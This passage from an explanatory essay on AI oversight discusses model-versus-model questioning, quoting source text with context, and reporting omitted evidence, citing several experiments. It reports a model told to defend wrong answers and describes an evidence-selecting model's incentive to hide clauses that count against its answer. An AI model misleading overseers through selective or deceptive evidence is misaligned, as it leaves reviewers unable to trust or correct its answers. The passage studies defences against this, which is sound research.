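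The researchers haven't tested this with people. In related simulations, one language model questioned another freely, without random checks. On a set of hard science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted only 6 to 9% of the wrong answers that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was told to defend. But questioning an AI helps little when the judge can't tell good replies from bad ones. On a much harder test, where Sonnet was answering honestly, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong initial answers unchanged and only 25% of its right ones.

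### Making the selection representative

Showing the text around a quotation can give a fairer picture of the source. It would have helped readers of the hay sentence, who couldn't tell what "That's why" referred to. How the context is presented probably matters too. Only about a quarter of the people in the study by Kim and colleagues clicked on a link, whereas 64% of those in the study by Warren and colleagues opened both documents for every claim. The documents in the Warren study opened inside the same window, though the tasks also differed in other ways. Explanations seemed to discourage reading. People opened all the documents 83% of the time without an explanation, compared with 55 to 57% with one.

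Neither study compared quotations with and without their context. Even if context helps, it includes only the text near the quotation, and page 212 may be far from the three clauses the AI quoted.

Finding distant evidence requires a deliberate search for passages that count against the answer. The DeepMind assistant searched this way for every group that received help, so the experiment can't show how much the search contributed. Parrish and colleagues compared showing snippets for both answers with showing none, and Si and colleagues compared one-sided with two-sided explanations. A more direct test would give everyone the same number of quotations and vary only whether some count against the answer.

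The display could also report what the selector left out. For the lease, it might show that 46 clauses deal with ending the tenancy, that the answer quotes three of them, and that five of the others limit the tenant's rights. None of these experiments gave people such a report. The closest result comes from Si and colleagues, whose ten paragraphs lacked some necessary evidence for 18.5% of the claims. On those claims, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 80% to 68%, and people were also less accurate in every group that had help. Their screens showed no warning that evidence was missing.

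The selector shouldn't write this report, because its reward would fall whenever the report revealed evidence against its answer. A separate model could write it, and the overseer could check it by reading some of the unquoted clauses at random. If five of the 43 unquoted clauses limit the tenant's rights, an overseer who reads ten has a 75% chance of finding at least one. If only the clause on page 212 does, the chance of finding it is 23%, still far better than opening ten random pages of the lease. The list of 46 clauses also has to be complete, and a keyword search for "terminate" would miss a clause that used different words.
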